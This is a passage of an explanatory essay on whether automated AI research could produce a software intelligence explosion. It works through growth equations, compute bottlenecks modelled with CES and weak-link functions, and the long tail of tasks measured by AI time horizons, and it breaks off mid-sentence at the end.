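# Complementary inputs and long-tail capabilities as limits on automated AI research

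## How AI could speed up its own development

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code, analysing papers and generating data for training other AI systems. If they did all of it, each generation of systems could help to build a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Economists who have since modelled the process are less sure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion might not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of an essential input.

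Much of the doubt about whether AI could speed up its own development concerns shortages of other research inputs. Economists call inputs complements when a shortage of one limits what more of another can achieve. For example, a company with almost unlimited thinking power might still have to wait for computer chips. There may also be a "long tail" of awkward research tasks that AI cannot do, and of abilities that better algorithms alone do not produce. It is an open question how far a very large number of automated research attempts could overcome these limits.

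### What AI research consumes

*Research labour* is the thinking work in research, whether people or AI systems do it. If a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and a fixed stock of chips gained a million equally able AI researchers overnight, its research labour would increase about a thousandfold, but its other inputs would not change.

Most of those other inputs are kinds of computing power, or compute. *Experiment compute* goes to testing ideas, for example by training one model with a change to the training method and another without it. *Training compute* goes into the models that the laboratory intends to keep and use. *Inference compute* runs trained models, including the million AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate inputs and add *data*, the material a model learns from.

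An AI company could plausibly run a million copies of a model. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train one of the most advanced models could then use those chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected that figure to reach many millions within a few years. They also warn that the first AI systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

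In the imagined laboratory, the AI researchers also share chips with their experiments, so running more researchers leaves less compute for testing ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They found no public data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI systems as researchers.

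### Algorithmic efficiency and the feedback loop

A laboratory that cannot buy more chips can still use the ones it has more efficiently. The usual measure is *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed to match last year's model, efficiency has doubled. The training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Nobody knows the current rate with any precision. The range of estimates they list for all software improvements combined includes 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

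Now suppose the AI researchers find a way to run themselves with half the computing power. The same chips can then run two million of them instead of one million, and they should find the next improvement sooner. If this feedback loop keeps AI progress accelerating while hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed, the result is called a *software intelligence explosion*. Software here includes the model's design, the training method, the preparation of data, and the prompts and tools that surround the finished model. Some software improvements make AI researchers smarter instead of letting more of them run. To put both kinds on one scale, Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), say that software has doubled when an improvement speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies would.

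Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour rises 900-fold. Their central guess is that software would then improve 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. The laboratory in the example would get a jump of this sort on its first day, but there would be an explosion only if the pace kept rising afterwards. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the existing terms "foom" for the case where progress keeps accelerating and "fizzle" for the case where it slows down.

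### The growth equation

Most attempts to tell the two cases apart start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the economy as a whole:

rate of progress = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, for instance its algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of progress is how much A rises in a month or a year. R is the research effort at a given moment. The constant only sets the units.

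The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, which means a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up the work about 63-fold, before accounting for any shortage of chips.

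The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better. If β is zero, a research force of constant size would raise A by the same percentage every year, but if β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as A grows.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R becomes proportional to A, because doubling the software doubles the effective number of researchers. Replacing R with A in the equation makes the percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if the ratio λ/β, called the *returns to research* or r, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. This ratio is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

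Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy model whose numbers fit the imagined laboratory. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes two million researcher-months, so a million AI researchers finish it in two months. Each later doubling starts with twice as many researchers as the one before but needs more work. The table compares a case where the work triples with each doubling and one where it grows by 50%.

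| Doubling of software | AI researchers (millions) | Work if it triples (million researcher-months) | Months taken | Work if it grows by half (million researcher-months) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the work triples each time, r is about 0.63, and if it grows by half, r is about 1.7. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only when the work triples. If the work exactly doubled each time, r would be 1 and every doubling would take two months.

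The accelerating case cannot continue indefinitely. It implies infinitely many doublings within eight months, but a fixed set of chips has limited capacity, so r must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden guess that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system, and they assume that r declines steadily as systems approach it. They call this the most uncertain part of their model.

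Software progress can be fast even if it fizzles. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by measuring how many times software in some field doubled each time human research effort doubled.

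The best data come from chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted gains in playing strength into equivalent savings of computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is a little below the threshold but does not rule out a value above it. A cruder method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, gives 2.4 on the same data. A program for playing one game may also be a poor guide to research on general AI systems.

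The same paper estimates 1.44 for computer vision (image recognition). Its only measure of output there was an average rate of improvement, a doubling every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and one data point is not enough to test whether the equation fits the field. The estimate for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is 1.58. It has the same problem, and it measures savings in training data, whereas the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Erdil and colleagues also estimated 3.54 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 1.08 for programs that do linear optimisation, two older branches of computing that are even further from modern AI.

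The estimate for language models is among the higher ones. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort by the number of published papers on language processing. That count misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models depend on and which owe a great deal to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also made a second estimate from the growth of staff, computing budgets and training efficiency since late 2022, taking the staff and budget figures from OpenAI. This gives an r of roughly 0.95, even before any correction for experiment compute that stops growing.

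*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of the published figures and adds a new one. The new figure is the only one based mainly on inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. Tadepalli divides the growth of inference efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, 0.86, and gets 1.07. The 0.92 is the weak point because existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

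| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Running AI models (inference) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

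Forethought's researchers adjust figures like these rather than collect new data. Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4, then cut this to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for hardware that stays the same. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, from computer vision, and double it because better training also makes AI researchers more capable. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries that each larger scale of hardware opens up, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before full automation arrives. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. Several of these steps are large enough to move r across the threshold of 1, and they rest far more on judgement than on measurement, so the final 1.2 is weak evidence of whether the true value is above or below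 1.

Most of the central estimates of r are slightly above 1, and nearly all the ranges include 1. The range for language models excludes 1, but it depends on counting papers. All the estimates were also made while the supply of chips was growing quickly, and the imagined laboratory has no such growth. The evidence is compatible with an explosion but falls well short of showing that one would happen.

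Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the research, as they do today. They find that it would if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since AI coding agents arrived, and think this figure is rising.

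### Two long tails, and diminishing returns

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Better data would not fix this flaw. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to copies of an AI system. A million copies can make a million attempts at a task that none of them can do, and the equation would still count their effort as if it could substitute for the missing skill.

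The *long tail of research tasks* consists of the many parts of AI research, often lengthy or unusual, that AI cannot yet do. Suppose the AI researchers in the imagined laboratory write code and run experiments as well as anyone but lack the "taste" to judge which line of work to pursue for the next year. The 1,000 people must still make those judgements, which may hold up the rest of the research.

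The *long tail of capabilities* concerns what the research produces. Even if AI systems could do every research task and algorithmic efficiency rose very quickly, the resulting models might still lack certain abilities, because those abilities need larger training runs than the available chips allow or data that only the outside world can supply. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Progress on narrow capabilities could accelerate without a similar acceleration in broad ones, since AI may advance fastest where answers are easy to check, as in much of mathematics and coding.

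The feedback loop can stall if AI cannot do some research tasks, whereas missing capabilities can limit the systems the loop produces without stopping it. These problems overlap when research requires one of the missing capabilities. For example, if an AI system cannot acquire good judgement from better algorithms alone, it would also be unable to do the research tasks that require judgement.

Diminishing returns, which β measures, are a separate obstacle that would remain even if AI could do every research task and acquire every ability. Each idea can be found only once, and Tadepalli notes that AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The next idea takes more effort to find. Extra researchers supply some of that effort, and r indicates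 whether they supply enough, but adding copies of an AI does not complete a task that none of them can do. Tadepalli's model therefore uses separate quantities for the growing difficulty of ideas and the share of research tasks that AI can perform. In that model, even very fast gains in efficiency produce no explosion if the share grows too slowly.

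## Complementary inputs and the ceiling they set

Even if AI systems could do every research task, they would still need chips on which to test their ideas. If the stock of chips stays fixed, extra thinking may at some point stop making research any faster. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI research needs several inputs, chiefly research labour and experiment compute.
2. These inputs are complements.
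3. Better software cannot expand at least one of them.
4. Therefore research has a maximum pace, however much labour AI supplies, and acceleration must stop.

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that when productivity grows unevenly, the weakest sector may hold back the whole economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI made writing 100 times faster but did not speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because essays can't substitute for buildings.

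Tom Davidson describes the equivalent worry about AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and new ideas keep getting harder to find and take more experiments. Researchers can compensate for a while by using their chips more efficiently, but progress slows once they can't improve efficiency any further.

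Davidson doubts the conclusion and raises objections to all three premises. Against premise 1, he argues that laboratories may not need compute-heavy experiments. They might extrapolate from small ones or build better tools around finished models, and only one approach would have to succeed. Against premise 3, he points out that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments.

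Most of his objections concern premise 2. The usual evidence that labour and equipment are complements comes from other industries and covers extra workers but not smarter ones. He considers this evidence error-prone, mostly short-term and limited to a narrow range of conditions. He also finds the resulting limits on AI progress implausibly low.

One can also accept all three premises but dispute how much they matter. A maximum of twice today's pace would rule out an explosion, but a maximum of 1,000 times might make little difference for a long time. One needs a formula to say which is more likely.

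### The formula and its ceiling

Economists often describe complements with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Davidson applies it to AI research by letting L stand for research labour, K for compute and Y for the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so a Y of 10 means ten times today's pace. The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much compute matters at today's mix of inputs. If α is 0.5, adding 1% more compute speeds up progress by about 0.5%, and so does adding 1% more labour.

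The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1−ρ), so when ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

In that case there is a ceiling. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because raising a number to a negative power means dividing by it. Only the compute term remains. With K fixed at 1, this leaves:

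maximum pace = α^(1/ρ)

If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, the maximum is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. If ρ is −0.4, it is about 6 times. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling. With α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress ten times as fast, and a further hundredfold increase multiplies the pace by ten again.

The table shows how the pace rises with research labour when α is 0.5 and compute is fixed.

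| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When the inputs are only mild complements, the pace approaches the ceiling very slowly as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, reaching half the ceiling takes about 14,000 times today's labour, and reaching 90% of it takes about 230 million times. With 1,000 times today's labour, the pace at ρ = −0.2 is only a third of what it would be at ρ = 0. Davidson understates this difference when he concludes that the exact value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

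Acceleration also stops long before the pace gets near the ceiling. If Y replaces research effort, R, in the growth equation, software progress keeps accelerating only while r times the percentage gain in Y from 1% more labour is greater than 1. At today's mix, that gain is 0.5% if α is 0.5, so r would have to exceed 2 even if ρ were 0. This is consistent with Eth and Davidson halving their estimates of r when hardware stays the same.

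As the number of researchers grows, each additional 1% adds less to effective research effort. If the imagined laboratory adds a million AI researchers to its 1,000 people and ρ is −0.2, its effective research effort rises about tenfold. From then on, 1% more labour adds only 0.2% to that effort, and further acceleration would require an r above 5, which is higher than any of the estimates discussed earlier. If ρ is −0.1, further acceleration would require an r above 3. On these assumptions, the laboratory speeds up sharply and then gradually slows down.

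The conclusion changes if premise 3 is false and better software doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments the chips can run. Doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever the value of ρ, so neither input becomes scarce and an explosion again requires only that r be above 1. Readers commenting on *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* found that if software improves the two inputs at different rates, the slower-improving input limits progress when σ is below 1. The article itself finds that if software expands only labour, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that unlikely case, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion.

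### Weak links

The formula is one version of a broader idea in economics, that output depends on the weakest link in a chain of tasks. Kremer's (1993) version, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components.

In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. Each worker has a quality, q, which is the fraction of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task on average. Output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

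output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If 20 workers each have a quality of 0.99, the product keeps 82% of its value, compared with 36% if each has a quality of 0.95. Raising every worker from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore more than doubles the product's value, but making only one of them perfect would add about 5%.

Kremer assumes that several poor workers cannot replace one good one. A firm can still repeat the whole process many times, as an AI company could by running copies of its AI researchers. If the AI gets one crucial step right once in 100 tries, 100 complete attempts should produce about one success, provided someone can recognise it. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers catch mistakes early and stop work on defective items. In this case, the best workers do the last stages, where a mistake ruins the most prior work.

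Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the weak-link idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, combined in a CES function with negative ρ. If AI takes over a fixed share of the tasks, research becomes more productive, but the number of human researchers still limits it, so the economy gets a one-off gain and then returns to its old long-run growth rate. If people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking, however, growth could rise permanently.

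If machines do every task, growth can accelerate until output becomes infinite in finite time, unless ideas get harder to find too quickly. Whether such an explosion needs complete automation depends on σ. If σ is exactly 1, growth can explode with only half the tasks in production and research automated, so long as new ideas raise output strongly enough.

Aghion and colleagues compare Colossus, a British computer from 1943, with the fastest supercomputer of 2016. Calculations per second rose by a factor of more than 100 billion, yet economic growth did not speed up. Power plants improved far less over the same period, partly because thermodynamics limits their efficiency. The comparison is good evidence that one input can improve enormously without transforming a whole economy, but it is weaker evidence about AI research, where growth in computing helped make modern systems possible.

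Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

new output ÷ old output = [1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of total spending that originally went to those tasks. This is the earlier ceiling in another form, with s equal to 1−α. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ were 0.5. Automating half of all paid labour would have a larger effect, because that half accounts for a third of GDP. GDP would rise by less than a fifth at the paper's preferred σ of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

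They base their choice on studies of how easily businesses replace workers with capital, such as machinery. Oberfield and Raval estimate this σ at 0.5 to 0.7, Young at 0.4 to 0.5, and a review by Gechert and colleagues argues for 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits on σ between individual tasks, because a business can also change which tasks its machines do. They add that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. A σ below 1 would produce this pattern.

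Researchers at Epoch AI applied Oberfield and Raval's estimate for US manufacturing to AI. That estimate, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They wrote that complements this strong would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but warned that no good estimate existed for AI research itself. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* has since estimated the elasticity for AI laboratories at 2.58 or −0.10, depending on how compute is counted. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 would be even more restrictive than the 0.7 Epoch used. At 0.3, with α at 0.5, an infinite number of AI researchers would speed up progress by only 35%.

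### Past automation and future growth

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to estimate how much growth the United States would have lost if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did. They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. In their account, better machines produce lasting growth mainly by spreading to new tasks.

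The measurement behind this result is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated they were in each decade. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation proceeded at half the rate the tool reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The broad conclusion is less sensitive to σ, since the economy would still lose at least 57% of its productivity growth at a σ of 0.1.

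They simulate a future economy in which automation also speeds up the search for ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060.

That explosion happens only if no task permanently requires people. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, infinitely productive machines on the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

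Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this assumption. Another dispute is over the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he attributes to Jones, because he expects automation to come sooner.

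An AI laboratory has fewer weak links than a national economy. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a house and running a kindergarten as examples of work that people may still do for decades, and AI research needs neither. If AI systems did all the thinking in a laboratory, the most obvious remaining weak link would be compute. The economy-wide forecasts are therefore of little use for predicting how fast AI research could go, although the logic of weak links still applies there.

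### How far to trust the ceiling

The calculated ceiling depends on how scarce each input is today. In a thought experiment from one reply to Davidson, the world has the same compute as ours, but a single person, Bob, does all the AI research and thinks ten times as slowly as a typical researcher. An economist there who set α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4 would conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about 6 times as fast as Bob. Today's AI companies already work far more than 6 times as fast as Bob would.

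The economist's mistake is to set α at 0.5. Bob has more compute than he can use, so extra help would speed him up much more than extra compute would. Suppose compute and labour are in balance in the imagined laboratory when it has 1,000 people, before the AI researchers arrive. Bob's labour is then a ten-thousandth of the laboratory's. With ρ at −0.4, the correct α for his world is about 0.025, and the ceiling is about 10,600 times his pace. That is the same absolute speed as 5.7 times the laboratory's pace, so the formula gives consistent results when α is set correctly.

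It is hard to know which value of α fits today's companies. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 3,125 times today's pace if α is 0.2, 32 times if it is 0.5, and 3 times if it is 0.8. Davidson defends a value around 0.5 by arguing that both inputs must be valuable, since companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers and those researchers want more compute. This evidence rules out a case as extreme as Bob's, but it hardly helps distinguish an α of 0.2 from one of 0.8.

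A strongly negative ρ is also hard to square with history. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, while research labour grew between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. If ρ were −0.4 and the inputs were in balance in 2025, 1% more labour in 2012 would have sped up progress by at most 0.025%. Hiring more AI researchers in 2012 would have made almost no difference, which is hard to believe. Davidson accepted that this counts against any ρ below −0.2 in the simple formula. He thought it counted less against a version that replaces compute with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, since that number has changed much less.

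The industrial estimates of σ also cover a narrow range of conditions. Davidson notes that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. When labour doubles and α is 0.5, the formula gives nearly the same pace for different values of ρ: 1.41 at ρ = 0, 1.40 at ρ = −0.2 and 1.38 at ρ = −0.4. Yet there is no ceiling at ρ = 0, while the ceilings for the other two values are 32 and 6. Economists can estimate σ more precisely by studying how businesses respond to changes in wages and prices, but only for mixes of inputs close to the present one. Nobody has tested whether σ stays constant when one input becomes a million times more plentiful.

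The same studies measure the effect of adding workers to a business, not of making its workers think better or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess, 6 times, slightly exceeds the ceiling for unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4, without anyone surpassing human ability. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better judgement about which experiments to run could substitute for some compute.

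### Whether substitution gets easier with time

Estimates of σ are generally higher over longer periods. Davidson's explanation comes from a 2003 paper by Charles Jones. A business that suddenly has many more workers cannot use them well with its existing equipment and methods, so σ is low at first. Over the years people invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs, and σ rises to about 1. Davidson suggests that millions of fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, in which case the ceiling might disappear almost at once.

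The parallel is imperfect because businesses also built new equipment over those longer periods, while the imagined laboratory cannot add chips. New ways of doing research may need testing, and AI researchers cannot speed up a long training run just by thinking faster. In Jones and Tonetti's model, businesses can reassign tasks from people to machines, but weak links still delay growth for decades. How much reorganisation would help depends on whether there are good methods that use a lot of thought and very little compute.

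In principle, enough thought could replace an experiment entirely. Davidson describes an unlimited number of AI researchers doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, an example he tentatively credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It shows that a strict ceiling cannot hold if labour is infinite. In practice, this would not solve a shortage of chips, because the AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more computation than the experiment they replaced.

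Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He infers this range from his estimate of how much abundant labour could speed up research. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with that labour, he finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Because the range for ρ is derived from a judgement about the ceiling, it is not independent evidence of how high the ceiling is. He puts the chance of an explosion despite limited compute at 10–40%, where an explosion means software gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

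## The long tail of research tasks that AI cannot yet do

A shortage of chips could cap the pace of research even if AI did all the thinking. If AI can do only part of the thinking, the people who must do the rest become scarce too. Tadepalli calculates how much this would hold back an AI laboratory, using a model much like the one Aghion, Jones and Jones built for the whole economy.

### The limit set by human tasks

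In Tadepalli's model, research consists of a wide range of tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. (The letter α no longer stands for the weight on compute.) The tasks are complements, so a large amount of finished code doesn't make up for a shortage of good projects. The laboratory has a fixed number of people, L, and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers.

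When AI researchers are plentiful, the laboratory does best to move all its people to the tasks that AI cannot do. Even with unlimited AI researchers, its effective research effort cannot exceed:

maximum effort = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another.

The limit is the product of two gains. If AI does 90% of the tasks, people can give the remaining 10% ten times as much attention as before. Unlimited AI work on the other tasks also makes up for part of the shortage of human work, by an amount that depends on σ. At a σ of 0 it makes up for none of the shortage, so the limit is ten times what the people could do alone. At 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, it multiplies the limit by about 37, to 367.

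The table gives effort as a multiple of what the people could do alone. The last column applies the full formula to the imagined laboratory, where 1,000 people now work with a million AI researchers that can do only some of the tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.61 | Effort with a million AI researchers, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 367 | 207 |
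| 99% | 100 | 134,000 | 959 |

The value of σ matters more as automation increases. At 50% automation, the limit is three times as high with σ = 0.61 as with σ = 0, but at 99% it is more than 1,300 times as high. Nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and treats any value from 0 to 0.83 as possible.

The last column also shows that the scarce input changes as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. When AI can do half of them, the laboratory is already close to its limit, and more AI researchers would hardly help. At 99%, it cannot get close to the limit, because total effort cannot exceed the combined number of people and AI researchers, which is 1,001 times the original staff. The laboratory would then need more AI researchers, and with a fixed stock of chips it can get them only by making the software more efficient.

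### Two conditions for an explosion

Software progress therefore has to do two jobs. It must keep shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do, which Tadepalli calls capability, and it must keep raising the amount of AI labour that each chip supplies, which he calls efficiency. He assumes that the human share, 1−α, falls in proportion to A^(−μ) as the level of software, A, rises, while the labour per chip grows in proportion to A^η. With λ and β as in the growth equation, each job has its own version of the returns to research:

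efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ [(1−σ)β]

Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the human limit doubles for the same increase in effort. Tadepalli proves that an explosion requires both to be above 1, and that the lower one determines long-run growth.

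If efficiency improves quickly but AI can still do only 90% of the tasks, the million AI researchers become a billion, yet research effort never exceeds 367 times its original level. Growth then slows because new ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI instead learns one task after another but never gets cheaper to run, the same million AI researchers have to cover more and more of the work, and a research force of fixed size cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

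Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026) deals only with capability. As Tadepalli describes it, research is like picking apples from a tree, and AI can reach apples up to a certain height. AI labour is abundant in the model, so progress depends on how fast AI's reach grows rather than on the number of pickers.

Assuming unlimited AI labour is reasonable when people are the scarce input. In the hypothetical laboratory, this assumption would overstate research effort by only 2% when AI can do half the tasks, but about 140-fold when it can do 99% of them. Whether the amount of AI labour matters therefore depends on the share of tasks AI can do.

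### Measuring the tail by task length

The ideal data for estimating capability returns would be a list of all research tasks and a record of when AI learned to do each one. No such record is public, so Tadepalli uses the *time horizon*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates how an AI system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%. A system with a four-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

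The length of tasks that the best AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days counting only from 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the version of Claude available in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that a newer version two years later managed 12-hour tasks. METR measured a still more capable version, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, about the limit of its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that in November 2026 progress was still fast and had become harder to measure.

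Tadepalli converts the horizon into a share of tasks with two assumptions. AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern that also describes large fortunes and big cities, in which extreme cases are rare but never stop appearing:

share of working hours in tasks longer than T ∝ T^(−k)

The smaller the tail index, k, the more of the work is in very long tasks. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from METR's tasks. At that value, each doubling of AI's horizon multiplies the human share of the work by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, so it automates about 60% of what remained. If 10% of a laboratory's work today is beyond AI, that share would fall to 4% after one doubling, 1.6% after two and 0.7% after three, but it would never reach zero.

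The capability returns follow from the speed at which this happens:

capability returns = (k × s × horizon growth) ÷ [(1−σ) × growth of research staff]

The horizon grows at 1.93 a year on a logarithmic scale and research staff at 0.86. The factor s, set at 0.46, removes the part of horizon growth that Tadepalli attributes to larger training runs rather than better software. The result is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. His estimate for efficiency returns, 1.07, is barely above it. At these values, doubling cumulative research effort raises the human limit about 11-fold but makes AI researchers only 2.1 times as efficient. An efficiency gain of less than 2 times would mean a slowdown.

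Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so it extends well below 1, as the range for efficiency does. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range:

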